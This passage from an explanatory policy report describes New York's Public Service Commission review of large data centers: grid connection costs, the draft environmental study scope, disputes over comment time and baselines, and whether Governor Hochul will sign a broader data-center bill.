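
Hochul's order placed the study inside a proceeding that the PSC had opened on 12 February, six days after the senators introduced S9144. The proceeding carries out Energize NY Development, an initiative from the governor's January speech. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) lists the proceeding's aims, which include modernizing the connection process, making grid upgrades more predictable, keeping the grid reliable and making data centers bear the costs they impose. The PSC also wants policies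 that take account of the state climate law, and ways for large new customers to lower rates for everyone.

The PSC therefore set out both to protect households and to help some large customers connect faster. It favors projects that create jobs, and it noted that data centers often create fewer jobs than other industries the state wants to attract. It may require data centers to supply their own power or storage, accept power cuts, sign long contracts or pay extra charges.

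New York utilities cannot simply refuse to serve data centers. A utility must serve a building within 100 feet of its electric lines once the owner applies and pays. Customers who need new equipment must pay to install it.

The PSC has dealt with a smaller version of the cost problem before. Some upstate towns run their own utilities and receive a limited amount of cheap hydropower. When customers use more than that, the town buys more expensive power and spreads the cost across all of them. In 2018, amid concern about cryptocurrency miners and data centers, the PSC let these utilities charge such customers separate rates.

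Suppose a town gets 100,000 MWh of hydropower a year at $20 per MWh, and its residents use 90,000 MWh. If a miner then uses 30,000 MWh a year, the town has to buy another 20,000 MWh at $60 per MWh.

| | Residents pay per MWh | The miner pays per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the cost | $26.67 | $26.67 |
| The miner pays for the extra power | $20.00 | $46.67 |

The town has records of how much extra power it bought and at what price, but the PSC would have no such record of how data centers affect statewide wholesale prices.

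Federal regulators could also limit what the PSC can do. In October 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) invited comments on a proposal to take authority over connecting large loads to the transmission system. In June 2026, it ordered NYISO and New York's transmission owners to review and justify how they connect such loads, according to Phillips Lytle. In slides on that order, NYISO (2026) said its application process for large loads seeking transmission service may need improvement. If FERC took over high-voltage connections, the PSC would probably keep control of local lines and retail rates.

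### What the draft scope covers

The PSC issued a draft scope for the GEIS on 17 September, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). It also issued a "positive declaration", a formal finding that its planned changes could have significant environmental effects. Under SEQRA, the PSC will probably have to complete the GEIS before adopting new rules on connections and costs. A slow study could therefore delay both protection for households and permits for data centers.

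The draft covers the construction and operation of large data centers, and possible changes to how they connect and who pays. Its subjects include:

- land, farmland, wildlife, floodplains, surface water and groundwater
- air quality, noise, odor, lighting and public health
- transportation, energy use, historic resources and community character
- effects on disadvantaged communities, and consistency with the state climate law

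DPS would also study alternatives, including taking no action, and identify harm that nobody can avoid or reduce.

The draft scope is broader than some supporters of the June Act had expected. In July, Kelles said the Act's study would cover subjects that the governor's would not, including farmland, public health and electronic waste. The draft includes the first two, but news accounts of it do not mention electronic waste or the tax breaks that the Act would have DEC examine.

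### The fight over time and hearings

The PSC at first gave the public until 20 October to comment and scheduled no hearings. On 16 October Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for five public hearings and a 120-day comment period, which would have run until mid-January, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). Krueger argued that most New Yorkers had no idea they could comment on a document about "Large Load Interconnection".

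Her press release also claimed, too strongly, that anything left out of the final scope "cannot be part of" the study. State regulations let people raise an issue later if they explain why it matters and why they did not raise it during scoping, but it is easier to get a subject into the study at the start.

The PSC extended the deadline by about two weeks, to 4 November, the day after the election for governor. Opponents of data centers rallied outside a PSC technical conference on 28 October and demanded more time, hearings and a leading role for DEC. They pointed to the state's earlier review of fracking, which had public hearings at the same stage and involved DEC and the Department of Health, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026).

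### Whether the scope is too narrow

On 4 November, 24 groups, including Earthjustice and Seneca Lake Guardian, told the PSC that the draft concentrated on how data centers connect to the grid and risked neglecting bills, air, water, noise, health and climate. The PSC says the draft already includes water, air quality, public health and community impacts, according to *Who pays for AI?* (2026). The groups replied that listing subjects is not enough without clear roles for other agencies and specific protections.

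The PSC announced in September that its study would evaluate the environmental impacts of building and operating data centers. A form letter in NRDC's *Protect New York from Data Center Threats* later overstated the shortcomings of the PSC's plan by saying that it "does not include environmental impacts of construction and operation of data centers".

The groups have a better argument about the baseline, the situation against which DPS would measure the effects of new rules. According to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), the draft's "no action" scenario assumes that companies keep building data centers without new protections. The groups want DPS to also study a scenario with no new or expanded data centers in New York.

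The choice could change the study's apparent findings. Suppose new data centers would use 10 million gallons of water a day under existing rules and 8 million under new ones.

| Baseline | Effect of the new rules |
|---|---|
| Companies build under the existing rules | 2 million gallons a day saved |
| Companies build no new data centers | 8 million gallons a day more |

Studies of new rules usually use the first baseline because it shows what would happen if the PSC did nothing. But legislators cannot use it to find out what the industry's growth would cost the state, which was the main reason for a pause. DPS could include both baselines without much extra work.

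The groups also questioned whether the PSC has the right expertise. Air pollution, water, land use and toxic exposure are mainly matters for DEC and the Department of Health, and the groups said the draft does not explain how either agency would take part. The concern is fair because the study could shape DEC's later permit decisions. The groups also asked DPS to consider a mandatory state permit for every new or expanding data center, since some large ones can proceed without any state permit. The governor's pause does not stop those sites.

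On electricity bills, the groups objected that the draft does not specify which reforms the PSC is considering. This is partly a problem of timing, because PSC staff have until 12 February 2027 to publish the white paper that will recommend reforms, and the PSC's secretary can extend that deadline. The public therefore had to comment on how to study the reforms before seeing them.

New York City made a milder criticism. It asked the PSC to clarify parts of the draft so that the GEIS would cover the full range of possible growth, cumulative effects, reliability, water, environmental justice and climate. The city wrote that the PSC needs enough information to take a "hard look" at these effects, the test New York courts apply to environmental reviews. If the final study doesn't address a serious objection, critics could cite their comments in a lawsuit.

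*Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers' effects* (2026) reports that the lake association wants the study to examine water supplies, lake temperatures and aquatic life, as well as the electrical equipment that data centers need. News coverage of the scope does not mention comments from utilities, developers or NYISO.

### Where the power would come from

Speakers at the October technical conference assumed that fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035–2040, according to Earthjustice. On 16 November, Earthjustice asked the PSC to hold another conference, this one on renewable power and storage (readMedia, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul*, 2026). The PSC can refuse because its February order requires only one conference.

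Earthjustice opposes new fossil fuel plants, so its account of the conference may be selective. But the assumption matters because it affects the study's estimates of costs and emissions. Gas plants can run on calm nights, but their owners need years of revenue to recover the cost of building them. If the state enforced its 2040 target for zero-emission electricity, a gas plant that opened in 2030 would have only ten years to recover that cost, unless it could switch to a clean fuel.

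The June Act's renewable power requirement would start at one-third in 2030, so data centers could use a good deal of gas power in the first five years. But if Hochul signed the Act, a plan to rely entirely on fossil fuels until 2035 would break the law.

### When the study might be finished

The PSC does not appear to have announced a finish date for the study. Hochul's one-year target falls on 14 July 2027, just over eight months after comments closed. In that time, the state would have to settle the scope, write a draft, take comments for at least 30 days, publish the final GEIS, and wait at least ten days before issuing findings.

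The state has moved faster on data centers than it did on cryptocurrency mining. The last column shows when the state would complete the next two steps if they took as long as they did in DEC's mining review.

| | Cryptocurrency study | Data center study |
|---|---|---|
| Pause begins | 22 November 2022 | 14 July 2026 |
| Comments on the draft scope close | 9 February 2024 | 4 November 2026 |
| Final scope | April 2024 | January 2027, at DEC's pace |
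| Draft impact statement | May 2025 | February 2028, at DEC's pace |

DPS's head start on electricity could let it beat that pace, but the broader study the groups want would probably take longer.

The groups have little reason to hurry, since the pause continues until DPS finishes its study. Eric Weltman of Food & Water Watch complained in October that Hochul was rushing toward "a shoddy analysis that would end the moratorium". Developers want a quick study, although it would do them little good if a court later overturned it.

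### The election for governor

*Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Hochul soundly defeated Bruce Blakeman on 3 November. Blakeman had opposed a statewide moratorium, and after his defeat developers can no longer count on a new governor to revoke the order.

Liz Moran of Earthjustice said the result "confirmed that Governor Hochul did the right thing" on data centers. The result is weak evidence for that, because voters were choosing a governor and may have cared more about other issues. But Siena's August poll suggests the order did not hurt her, since Blakeman took the less popular position even within his own party.

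### The campaign for the June Act

The governor's order made the bill less urgent. Burns (2026) reported in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill was a low priority while the moratorium was in effect. Its sponsors kept pushing for it. French (2026) reported in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* that Kelles called the order the beginning of "an important process" and said the next step was to sign the bill. French also wrote that Democratic lawmakers wanted Hochul to sign "elements" of the bill, so some may have been willing to accept changes.

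In August, Gonzalez and other legislators toured towns where developers had proposed data centers. About 200 people gathered in Lansing to support the bill, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*. The Business Council still opposed it, particularly the rising renewable power requirement (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026).

The delay was not unusual. Hughes (2026) reported in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that the legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026, and that Hochul had signed just over 175 of them between the end of the session and early September. She often leaves the most disputed bills until late in the year. In 2025 she waited until mid-December to announce that she would sign a bill on medical aid in dying.

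By 23 November the governor had acted on a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she had agreed to at least five chapter amendments. Dalban reported that the June Act had not yet reached her desk on 2 December, when Gonzalez spoke at another rally for it.

Hochul's office and the sponsors have not published the terms of any deal. An amendment would most obviously address the overlap between the Act and the order. As written, the Act would have DEC do its own study while DPS worked on the GEIS, and some data centers would face two pauses with different rules. An amendment could combine the studies or raise the Act's 20 MW threshold to the order's 50 MW. Raising the threshold would remove one of the Act's main additions to the order, its coverage of sites between 20 and 50 MW.

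Signing the Act unchanged could also lengthen the pause for large sites. If Hochul signed it on 31 December 2026, the Act's pause would run more than five months past her July target for ending the order's pause.

### The deadline for a decision

News reports say Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bill, but her deadline depends on when the legislature delivers it. She usually has ten days from delivery. For bills delivered from 22 December onward, she has 30 days under a practice that Reinvent Albany questions.

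| If the bill reaches her on | She must act by | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | 18 December 2026 | It becomes law |
| 28 December 2026 | 27 January 2027 | It dies |

A late delivery would let Hochul kill the bill without vetoing it, though doing so could hurt her politically after two-thirds of each house voted for it. A veto in the last days of December would leave legislators almost no time to override it before their term ends on the 31st.

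If the bill fails, the order stays in force. Data centers of 20 to 50 MW would face no statewide pause, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce their rules on rates, hearings and renewable power in 2027.
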